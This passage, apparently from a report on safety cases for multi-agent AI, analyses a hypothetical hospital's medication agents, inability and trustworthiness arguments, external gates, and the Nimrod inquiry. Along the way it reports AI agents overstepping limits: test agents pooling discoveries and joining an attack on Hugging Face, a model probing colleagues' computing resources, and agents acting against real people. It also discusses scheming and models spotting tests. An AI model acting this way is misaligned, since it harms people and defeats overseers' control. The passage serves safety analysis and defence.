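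More frequent events give an earlier warning. If the checking agent normally rejects 10 orders a day, a rise to 20 would stand out immediately. A fall to 2 could be more worrying, because the agent might have stopped detecting errors, so the indicator also needs a lower limit.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes "invalidation latency" as a measure of how well such arrangements work. It is roughly the time between an assumption becoming false and people withdrawing the claims that depend on it. At 1,000 orders a day, a latency of three days means 3,000 orders are sent under a safety case that no longer applies.

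The hospital would probably do best to freeze one complete set of agents and replace it only under a written plan. It could use expiring claims for things it can't freeze, such as its mix of patients. Because a claim might expire overnight, when patients still need medication, the hospital also needs enough doctors on duty who can order medication by hand.

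## Arguing that the agents cannot or will not cause the harm

Companies that train large models usually argue either that a model isn't capable of causing some serious harm, or that it is capable but can be trusted not to. A hospital that buys its agents from such a company would probably receive one of these arguments with them. Both arguments are mainly about a single model, so they are less convincing when several agents work together.

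The argument from inability resembles removing a hazard, which Feakins and colleagues call hazard elimination and put first in risk management, ahead of making the harm rarer or less severe. For example, a factory that replaces a flammable solvent with water can no longer have solvent fires. But the factory knows the solvent is gone because it stopped buying it, whereas a model's developer has usually just looked for a dangerous ability and not found it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data comes closer to elimination, but Feakins and colleagues doubt that it can be complete, given how much data a large model needs.

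Safety arguments of this kind are recent. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four for advanced AI: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy, or (for systems far beyond human ability) credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, sketched an inability argument for a model open to the public. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

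### An inability argument, step by step

Nobody could use this argument for the hospital's main hazard. An agent that can order the right dose of insulin can also order ten times as much, and taking away the second ability would take away the first. The argument suits harms that are separate from the agents' work, such as breaking into the hospital's payroll system. For that harm, it might go as follows:

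1. **Threat model.** The writer describes how the harm could happen. An agent might find a password in a staff message, use it to log in to another computer and get from there to the payroll.
2. **Proxy tasks.** The writer designs tests that resemble these steps and are safe to run, for example on a copy of the network with invented staff and salaries.
3. **Elicitation.** Testers try to get the model's best performance. They give it good tools, expert instructions and many attempts, and may use a version that doesn't refuse.
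4. **Margin.** The writer chooses a score that would be worrying, and requires the model to fall well short of it.
5. **Inference.** Any model that could break into the payroll would do well on the proxy tasks. This model did badly, so it can't break into the payroll.

The argument depends mostly on the first sentence of the last step, because a model could fail every proxy task and still reach the payroll if the threat model omits a route to it. The third step matters because poor instructions alone may explain a model's bad performance. Developers already accept this in principle, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes policies that call for tests of a model's full capabilities.

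Failing a test is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. If a model fails a proxy task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3% by the 3/n rule, which is too high to show inability in agents that run thousands of times a week. The safety margin therefore has to come from failure on tasks much easier than the real harm, not just from low scores on hard tasks.

Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Ruling that out from the operating record alone would take about 30 million years without such an event, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the model's limited capabilities. Experts set "red lines" for those capabilities, and the developer offers test results, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how people will improve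 the model after release. The margin below the red lines covers a year of better prompts and surrounding software, and some further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-future models.

The argument that agents cannot cause the harm also gets weaker as models improve. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyber abilities. Buhl and colleagues expected this to happen eventually, and suggested that developers of more dangerous models would have to argue from safeguards or from the model's unwillingness to do harm.

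Using a weaker model at the hospital would make the inability argument easier to make, but the model would probably misread more patient records.

### What a team can do that its members can't

Suppose that breaking into the payroll system takes five independent discoveries, and that an agent has a 10% chance of making each one in a run. The probability that a lone agent makes all five in one run is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A developer might argue that this agent is unable to break in, and that the safety margin is comfortable.

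If 100 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes all five discoveries is still only about one in 1,000. But if they can tell each other what they find, the group needs each discovery just once. The chance that nobody makes a particular discovery is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so the group almost certainly collects all five. The model is the same in both cases, and sharing makes far more difference than the number of agents does.

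This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, which is often false. If all the agents share a blind spot for one of the discoveries, the group never gets in, however large it is. Shared blind spots therefore strengthen an inability argument, although they make a checking agent less effective. Relying on them would be unwise, because adding one agent with a different model or different instructions could remove the blind spot.

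The clearest real example of sharing is OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026, in which agents pooled discoveries from runs that were meant to be separate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models had reduced safeguards, so that testers could see their full abilities, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Without a controlled comparison, we can't know how far a lone agent would have got. But the incident does mean that a safety case can't treat a capable model's runs as separate just because the designers intended them to be.

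Groups of agents outperform single agents in some controlled comparisons but not in others. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, groups did better on business goals than single agents built on the same model. But when 15 models answered questions on Colombian law, the majority vote scored lower than the best model alone. The difference probably depends on whether the group can recognise a success. Agents can test a password, so the group succeeds if any member finds it. On a legal question, a member may have the right answer and the group may still vote for a wrong one. Many of the harms that developers worry about involve searching for something that plainly works, and for those a team's ability is closer to the best result any member gets than to the average.

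Dividing the work can also defeat an inability argument. A model might lose track of a long project when working alone but complete each piece of it easily. If another agent keeps the plan and hands out the pieces, the group can finish a project that no member could finish alone. Refusals may not prevent this, because an agent that would refuse the whole project might accept a small part that looks harmless.

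Different permissions have a similar effect. In the permission laundering example, psychiatric notes leave the hospital although neither agent exceeds its permissions. Tests of each agent alone would suggest that it can't leak the notes, but only because it lacks the permissions, not the ability.

A developer could fix much of this by treating the team as part of elicitation. Testers already try better tools and instructions, and they could also give the model other agents to work with, a shared notebook and a project manager. The developer could then make an inability claim about a specified arrangement, such as "up to ten agents with these permissions". The hospital, which runs four agents, could use that claim if its own arrangement were no more powerful. The claim would be much less useful to a company whose agents start other agents as they work, because nobody can test the largest team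 that might form.

Even the margin in Buhl and colleagues' sketch might not be enough, because a year of progress in surrounding software could include a new way of organising agents, and it's hard to forecast how much that would add to the agents' capabilities.

### Arguing that the agents can be trusted

A developer who can't argue that a model is unable to cause harm may argue instead that it won't. The obvious evidence is good behaviour in tests, but the developer can also cite how it trained the model, or studies of the model's internal workings. Tests cover only the situations that somebody tried, while an argument from training is supposed to give a reason to expect the same behaviour in other situations.

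*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more fully worked-out arguments that an agent will not cause harm. It considers an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debates, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers so that a judge can reward honest ones. The argument that the agent won't sabotage the research rests on four claims, and using a group of agents instead of one affects some of these claims more than others.

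| Claim | What changes when the agent works in a group |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Little, since developers can test each agent |
| Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest | An honest agent can still repeat another agent's false statement |
| It won't become much less honest in use | Messages from other agents may put pressure on it |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | One agent's error becomes another agent's input |

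The last claim is reasonable for research, where people can repeat an experiment, but much less so for a hospital, where one order can kill someone.

Test results for trustworthiness have improved, but not to the point of "won't". Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. Training a model to reason about written safety rules before acting cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. This is good evidence that the training helps. A rate of nearly 1% would still be a lot in a system that handles 1,000 orders a day, although the tests were designed to provoke scheming and ordinary orders are not. (A model may also behave better because it recognises a test.)

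OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, when some of the company's staff used it, failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't captured. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, retrained the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations, the new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared, started exploring others without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

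The blog thezvi quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI slowed its training because unreleased models were showing what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI could hardly use a trustworthiness argument for those models.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports a similar experience from the institute's own tests, in which agents with internet access went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. This happened in a small number of runs, so a developer who watched only a few could easily have concluded that the agents were trustworthy.

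### Good behaviour under pressure from other agents

Rare misbehaviour matters more in a group. Suppose an agent working alone would start some forbidden action in one run out of 10,000. In a group of 100 such agents, the chance that at least one starts it is about 1%. This may do little harm if the others ignore that agent, but if they copy it, there is about a 1% chance that all 100 misbehave together, which is far worse than the single agent's misbehaviour that the developer measured.

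There is good reason to think that agents sometimes follow each other. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated in OpenAI's tests joined the attack on Hugging Face. The other 500 or so did not join, so communication doesn't always lead to misbehaviour, but a developer who had studied only those 500 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the group. In Shen and colleagues' study, agents ignored those that raised ethical concerns. Agents in debates often gave up correct answers when no other agent agreed with them.

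None of these agents needed bad intentions. An agent that usually defers to sensible colleagues is pleasant to work with and does well in ordinary tests, but the same habit makes it likely to go along with a bad plan. Groups can also improve behaviour, because a single correct objection sometimes keeps others from yielding to a wrong majority. Testing an agent alone can't show whether a group will make its behaviour better or worse.

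The hospital could measure this for the checking agent with a fairly small test. It could take 200 harmful orders that the ordering agent actually proposed and show each to the checking agent twice, in separate runs. In one run, the checking agent would see only the order and the patient record. In the other, it would also see a message such as "the consultant has already agreed to this". If it approved 20 of the orders without the message and 50 with it, its miss rate would have risen from 10% to 25%. The increase would be evidence of the effect of pressure, since only the message changed. The hospital should then use the higher figure in its safety case or stop the ordering agent from sending such messages.

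This test covers one kind of message, but in real use the ordering agent could also argue, repeat itself or invent a deadline. The hospital would get a better test by including messages from trials of the whole system than by writing them all itself. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the ordering agent changed, even if the checking agent stayed the same, because the pressure comes from the ordering agent.

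A trustworthiness argument also doesn't rule out mistakes, even for a single agent. Most of the hospital's risk comes from mistakes, and the record agent might be entirely honest and still overlook a penicillin allergy.

### What AI developers do now

AISI noted in 2024 that two developers mentioned safety cases in their plans for highly capable models. Anthropic included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its future rules, and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its levels of protection. A red team is a group of people who try to make the system fail. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues later proposed safety cases as a way for developers to carry out the safety frameworks they had already published. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why following the framework's general rules makes a particular system safe enough.

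OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of the most advanced kind. Ideally, these would be full safety cases. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

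The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documents cover the model's training, its isolation from other systems, and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer this report. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. At the time, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice.

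These are good rules, and the dissenting report in particular resembles what a nuclear inspector would want. But they specify who must examine the argument in much more detail than what would make it convincing. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, organises the company's protections by stage. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. Only some of these protections depend on the model being unable or unwilling to cause harm.

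British institutions have reached similar conclusions about the need for evidence but do not yet require it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, warns that progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices and that risks now emerge during development itself. AISI wants to help the industry agree on good practice and does not seek to impose requirements. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The MPs noted that AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

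Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting independent assessors with access much like an employee's. It recommends starting with model alignment, the monitoring of agents inside the company, and the agents' security controls and permissions. The last two concern how agents work in their surroundings, which tests of a released model can't reveal.

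A safety case for a group of agents is harder to find. Feakins and colleagues list 13 publications on safety cases for advanced AI, including templates, sketches and company frameworks, and none of the titles mentions a group of agents. The list is illustrative and may have missed one, but assessments usually cover individual models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its risk assessment to "covered models", mostly those OpenAI has released. A company that combines several such models may therefore have no published case to copy.

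### The criticism from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan object both to the late timing of these safety cases and to how AI researchers justify using them. The researchers cite the success of safety cases in other industries, but that justification works only if they also adopt the methods that made safety cases useful there.

Feakins and colleagues' complaint about hazards is probably the most important for the hospital. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. Three harmful medication orders a month would never reach it. A supplier could therefore give the hospital an excellent argument that the agents won't cause a catastrophe, without mentioning the harm its patients are most likely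 to suffer.

They also find a gap in the cyber template, where a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. SCSC warns about the same kind of gap. They dislike a proposal to write a separate safety case for the first phase of training, because decisions in one phase affect the others.

For comparison, they drew a GSN argument of their own. Its top goal is that an advanced AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. One branch addresses a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and the other addresses a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Each branch covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. For the weapons branch, the developer would start with the training data, then train the model on human preferences, then train it further to address the remaining risk.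 Someone has to accept any risk that is still left, including side effects such as the model flattering its users more.

The diagram is better organised than the safety cases criticised in the paper, and it requires developers to state what they did before the final tests. But its evidence comes from the same AI safety research, so its individual claims are no better supported. It also doesn't cover groups of agents.

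The AI side can reasonably reply that a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, whereas an aircraft designer decides how strong a wing should be and then builds it. Careful decisions during training can't yet replace tests, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from those decisions. OpenAI makes much the same point in its remark about unexpected complexity. Buhl and colleagues also say they used deployment as their main example, but that safety cases could inform development decisions too.

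The two sides are now closer on timing than they appear in the argument. OpenAI's September guidelines apply before and during training, which is roughly what York asked for. They still disagree about hazards, since developers continue to concentrate on a few extreme harms, and York seems to be right on this point.

Habli and other York researchers offer an alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects its social and technical parts so that a reader can trace one to the other. A grounded argument keeps established safety engineering practices, such as attending to context and matching effort to risk. The BIG argument starts with the whole system in its setting and works down to the model, whether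 that is a simple image classifier or the most advanced language model.

This order makes more sense for the hospital. The hospital would begin with patients, pharmacists and harmful orders, and would turn to the suppliers' claims about inability and trustworthiness only where a particular hazard depended on them. A report that the model can't break into other computers would support one claim about the payroll. But the York approach doesn't make that report more reliable, and the hospital would still have to find out whether the testers ever let the agents work together.

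## Arguing from limits enforced outside the agents

The hospital can't prove that its ordering agent will never propose ten times the right dose, but it can put ordinary software between the agents and the pharmacy to block such an order. The safety argument then depends mostly on a short program that engineers can analyse, and much less on a language model that they can't.

### Simple safeguards around complicated systems

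A nuclear reactor has a control system, which constantly adjusts its power, and a separate protection system. The protection system compares a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, with fixed limits. If the readings pass a limit, it shuts the reactor down, usually by dropping control rods into the core, whatever the control system is doing. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum's *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* distinguishes the complexity of a problem from the complexity of the program that solves it. Deciding whether a reactor is too hot is a simpler problem than running it efficiently, so the protection system can stay small enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

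In a 2001 paper, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a similar idea for software, the Simplex architecture. He questioned the belief that diverse software is robust, which Knight and Leveson had tested with their 27 programs, and suggested relying on simplicity instead. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a switch hands control to a simple standby controller if the complex one is about to cause trouble. According to Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's doctoral students, the resulting system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

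Sorting a list is an easy example. A fast new program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct even if the fast program has bugs, so nobody has to analyse the fast program.

Physical systems are harder, because the switch has to act in time. If the simple controller can recover a drone from a tilt of up to 30 degrees, switching at 35 degrees is too late. The system also needs a safe fallback. A reactor can shut down as long as it is still cooled afterwards, but a patient who needs insulin isn't safe when the software refuses every order. The hospital's fallback has to be a doctor who can prescribe, so Simplex, which hands control to a simpler controller, is a better model than a reactor shutdown.

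The argument still depends partly on how the agents behave. Suppose they propose five orders a day above the dose limit, and the safeguard misses one in 10,000 of these, which is about the rate IEC 61508 specifies for its highest integrity level. One such order then gets through roughly every five and a half years. If a new model proposes 50 a day, one gets through every 200 days. Software also doesn't miss orders at random. If the dose table has a wrong entry for one drug, the safeguard will pass every overdose that the entry allows, and a model that prescribes that drug more often will trigger the fault more often.

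### Limits for agents

The hospital can enforce several kinds of limit without changing the agents.

| Limit | Example in the hospital | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Only the submitting agent can send orders to the pharmacy | Which agent can have which effect |
| Spending or quantity limit | Each ward can use at most 20 ampoules of morphine a day | The total that the agents can use |
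| Rate limit | The agents can send at most 100 orders an hour | The number of bad orders before somebody reacts |
| Approval step | A clinician confirms any order above the dose limit | Actions that are too risky to leave to agents |
| Gate | Software checks every order against written rules | Actions that break a known rule |
| Halt | A senior nurse can stop all four agents at once | How long a recognised problem continues |

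These limits work better together. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the hospital's agents got stuck in a loop and sent ten orders a second, 350 orders would go out in 35 seconds without the rate limit, and about one with it. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the instruction. If nobody noticed the loop for three hours, the rate limit would still let 300 orders through.

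### What a gate guarantees

The guarantee of a gate is short: if an action ran, it passed the check. Huang writes it as

G ∀a (Exec(a) ⇒ g(s, a) = 0)

Here G means "at every step of every run", Exec(a) means that action a ran, and g(s, a) is 1 if the rule forbids that action in state s and 0 otherwise. The main advantage of gates over every kind of test is that the guarantee covers untested runs, because it follows from how the software carries out actions, whatever the agents propose.

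Huang replayed a gate of this kind on the recorded telecom runs, and it rejected all 30 forbidden line restorations. The replay stopped there, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through the gate. In the hospital, the submission software should be the only program with the pharmacy's credentials. If an old tool for repeat prescriptions also sends orders directly to the pharmacy, the gate's rules don't apply to those orders. An engineer has to look for such routes one by one.

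The gate also has to read the true, current state. A record can become outdated if, for example, a nurse adds an allergy after the check but before the order is sent. The hospital can prevent this by checking and sending in a single step during which nobody else can change the record. A wrong record is harder to handle. Huang separates the rule "never restore a line whose *recorded* contract has ended" from the same rule about the actual contract, and a gate can enforce only the first.

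Finally, an external limit can enforce only rules that somebody can write down as a check. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* use only the proposed action and the current contents of a database, so they can't enforce rules that need legal interpretation or human judgement. Such a gate could block penicillin for a patient with a coded penicillin allergy, but it couldn't enforce a rule against giving sedatives to a patient who seems confused.

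Engineers must also decide what happens when the gate crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the action then goes ahead, so a bug in the gate doesn't block good actions, but the guarantee does not hold for that action. The hospital should instead hold the order and send it to a clinician.

### A dose limit, step by step

Take the rule that no order above the dose limit reaches the pharmacy without a clinician's approval. The gate could enforce it as follows:

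1. The submitting agent proposes an order in fixed fields: patient, drug, dose and times per day.
2. The gate reads the patient's weight directly from the record and works out the limit from a table of drugs.
3. If the dose is within the limit, the gate sends the order.
4. If the dose is above the limit, or the weight is missing, the gate holds the order and alerts a clinician.
5. The clinician approves or rejects the order from a personal account that the agents can't use.
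6. After an approval, the gate confirms that the order and the record are unchanged, then sends the order once.

The gate would have caught the paracetamol overdose in the hospital's trial. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for a 4-kilogram baby is 60 milligrams, so the gate would have held the order for 600 milligrams. But if a nurse had typed the weight as 40 kilograms, the limit would have been 600 milligrams, and the gate would have followed its rule and passed the overdose. Another rule could hold any order where the recorded weight is implausible for the patient's age.

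In the safety case, the gate supports only the claim that every order the agents sent was within the table's limit for the recorded weight or had a clinician's approval, not that the dose was right or that the clinician thought about it. If 2% of the hospital's 1,000 daily orders are above the limit, clinicians have 20 to review. If managers lowered the limits until 30% were above, clinicians would have 300 to review, which would take five hours at a minute each, and they would probably start approving them without much thought.

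### Missing orders and misleading reports

A gate can't make an agent act. If the ordering agent never proposes a patient's insulin, the gate has nothing to check. Huang gives the example of a rule to run a diagnostic after every repair. No gate can enforce this rule, because "refusing calls cannot make an action happen".

One remedy is to check the agent's plan before it starts. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its plan in a small formal language, and a program then checks every path through the plan. One rule requires an agent that writes a file to read it back. A gate can block a write but can't guarantee a later read, so the plan checker rejects any plan that omits the read. The agent may still depart from its plan, so the software also checks at the end of the task for required steps the agent hasn't completed.

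The hospital could use a simpler check based on a timer. If a patient's record lists insulin and no insulin order exists two hours after admission, ordinary software alerts a nurse. The check works without the agents' help, but someone has to write a rule for each kind of order that might be missing.

A gate also can't check whether a message is true, but it can sometimes use facts from the database instead. In one task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy didn't allow. Agents with a gate that checked the booking record handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without one did so at most once.

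This doesn't work for facts that exist only in prose, or that are true but badly chosen. Suppose the ordering agent asks for approval of a high dose and adds that the patient tolerated it last year. The message would pass a fact check, but it leaves out that the patient's kidneys have since got worse. The approval screen should therefore show the clinician recent test results straight from the record, as well as the agent's explanation.

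### Two permitted orders that do harm together

A gate that checks each order separately would pass both of the paracetamol orders that added up to eight grams. Different drugs can add up in the same way. Suppose the hospital adds a second ordering agent for its pain team, and the gate holds any order for more than the equivalent of 100 milligrams of morphine a day. The ward's agent orders 60 milligrams of morphine a day. The pain team's agent orders 40 milligrams a day of oxycodone, which is about one and a half times as strong, so this is equivalent to another 60 milligrams of morphine. The gate passes both orders, although together they are equivalent to 120 milligrams a day.

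If each order is limited to L, n agents can order a total of nL even if each orders only once. The hospital could divide the limit and allow each agent 50 milligrams. The total would then stay within 100 if the gate also counted each agent's earlier orders, but an ordinary order for 60 would need approval even when the patient was taking nothing else.

A better fix is for the gate to keep a running total for each patient across all agents. It converts each new order to the equivalent amount of morphine, adds it to the total, and holds the order if the sum is above 100. In the example, the ward's order brings the total to 60, and the gate holds the pain team's order because it would bring the total to 120. The details matter:

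- The total has to include anything that doctors ordered by hand.
- The gate has to add an order to the total before sending it, and subtract it only if somebody cancels it.
- The gate has to finish with one order for a patient before it starts on the next. Otherwise, two orders that arrive together could both be checked against a total of zero.

This replaces the unwritten assumption in each agent's contract, that nobody else is ordering strong painkillers, with a number that the software maintains.

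A limit on a total cannot catch every dangerous combination. Morphine and a sleeping pill can each be safe alone but dangerously slow a patient's breathing when taken together. Prescribing software often includes a table of drug pairs that would catch this, although covering 1,000 drugs takes 499,500 pairs. Such a table would not catch one agent postponing a blood test while another raises the dose of the drug that the test was meant to monitor. A gate can block that combination only if somebody has already identified it as a hazard.

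### What enforcement costs and gains

The measured results range from very good to very poor, mainly because researchers have tested different kinds of safeguard.

*Reason Less, Verify More* added four gates to an airline's booking tools. With GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, the share of tasks with the right outcome rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. The chance of the agent getting a task right five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the share of tasks with the right outcome rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test. The gates cost very little to run because they made no calls to a language model.

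The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. A wrong rule blocks the same good action every time. If 40 out of 42 alerts at the hospital were needless, clinicians would soon ignore the two valid ones as well. Gates also added nothing on a set of retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden actions.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Dantas and colleagues cite it for safeguards blocking 94% of unsafe actions, but that figure probably overstates the protection. It is the share of runs with at least one rejection, and a run with one rejection may contain other unsafe actions that went through. After a block, agents recovered and completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The checking also multiplied the amount of text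 the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

But the study's safeguard wasn't a strict gate, because after three rejections in a row the software carried out the last proposal anyway. The same small language model also proposed and checked the actions, so the two roles probably shared blind spots. The study is good evidence against that design, but little evidence for or against gates made of ordinary code.

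He and colleagues combined a strict gate with the checked plan. The plan also gives a blocked agent an approved way to continue. They recorded no violations of their written rules on 207 tasks with four models. With AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor from 2025, agents followed the rules in 46.5% to 93.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

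| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria and within the rules | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

On airline and retail tasks, the agent completed more work at about twice the cost. On file and document tasks, it completed fewer than before, but most of its earlier completions had broken the rules. These tasks cost less than before because the agent needed only one plan and wasted fewer steps.

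The perfect record is due to the gate rather than the plan. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, agents with checked plans but no gate committed 22 violations in 50 airline tasks, and adding the gate reduced this to zero. That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gate enforced the same rules that defined a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Writing the 24 to 41 rules for each set of tasks took only a few hours, though a hospital's rules would surely take longer.

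*ActPlane* (2026) puts the limits in the operating system, where they apply to any program the agent starts. In 361 tasks that each asked for something unsafe, such as copying out passwords, the number of unsafe outcomes fell from 106 to 28. Software wrote the limits from the task descriptions, with no human tuning. For 58 tasks it wrote none, because the description named nothing the operating system could block. The limits also did little to stop agents from writing harmful text into permitted files. Dantas and colleagues mention that monitoring household agents reduced their unsafe actions by a similar proportion, about 65%.

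The agent's ability to recover after a refusal matters less in the hospital than in these experiments, because a held order goes to a clinician, who can write the correct one.

### Keeping a contract and being safe

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a stricter kind of gate. The people involved write down what must stay true, such as a limit on total spending, and a model of what each tool can do. For each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action keeps the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be very hard, so the Airlock can stay simple however capable the agent becomes.

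For a tool with input i, starting from state s, the central condition is

for every state s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

D(i, s, s′) means that s′ can occur while the tool runs, according to the tool's model, and C(s′) means that s′ satisfies the contract. If the agent can see only part of the state, the proof must hold for every state consistent with what the agent sees.

In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent can commit at most €2,000 and has already booked a hotel for €900. To make another booking with a maximum charge of €1,000, it only has to prove that the total of €1,900 is within the budget. No valid proof exists for a €1,200 booking. Nobody has to set a separate limit for each payment. The hospital could treat its limit on painkillers the same way, although the paper covers only one agent under one contract.

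Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. They assume that the checker is sound, that the models cover everything the tools can do, and that the Airlock and its control routine work as specified. They don't measure how often an agent would find its proofs in time.

Even a contract that nobody can break covers only what the software records. Ciliberto and colleagues name two further conditions for safety in the world. Fidelity means that the recorded state remains a valid description of the world. Adequacy means that any world which fits a compliant record is safe:

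ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

Here ρ(w, s) means that state s is a valid description of world w. Fidelity fails when a payment is within budget on record but the hotel charges an extra fee, or when the hospital records the baby's weight as 40 kilograms. Adequacy fails when a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, or when the hospital's rules limit morphine but not sleeping pills.

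The hospital's safety case therefore needs separate goals for the gate, the records and the rules. Engineers can test the gate's code thoroughly, or even prove it correct. To check the records, staff could reweigh 300 patients. If they found no serious errors, the 3/n rule would put the error rate at 1% or less. To assess the rules, the hospital could run the gate on the 200 harmful orders it collected to test the checking agent. If the gate held 80 of them, engineers could claim in the safety case that it stops about 40% of the ordering agent's harmful orders.

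## How reviewers judge whether the whole argument is good enough

The hospital could now write a safety case that combines its hazard analysis, its measurements of the checking agent and its gate. Someone who didn't write it must then decide whether the hospital may use the agents. Several organisations signed off a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, without any of them having properly checked it.

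### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case was about a year old. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

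The review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, which did the first two of its three phases, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and gave its customer the impression that it had finished. One of these hazards, H73, was the hot pipe, which the Ministry of Defence's project team later classed as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

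Three organisations had nominally looked at the Nimrod's hazards, but there was a common-cause failure among reviewers because many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of flying. Their confidence in the operating record was misplaced, since a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

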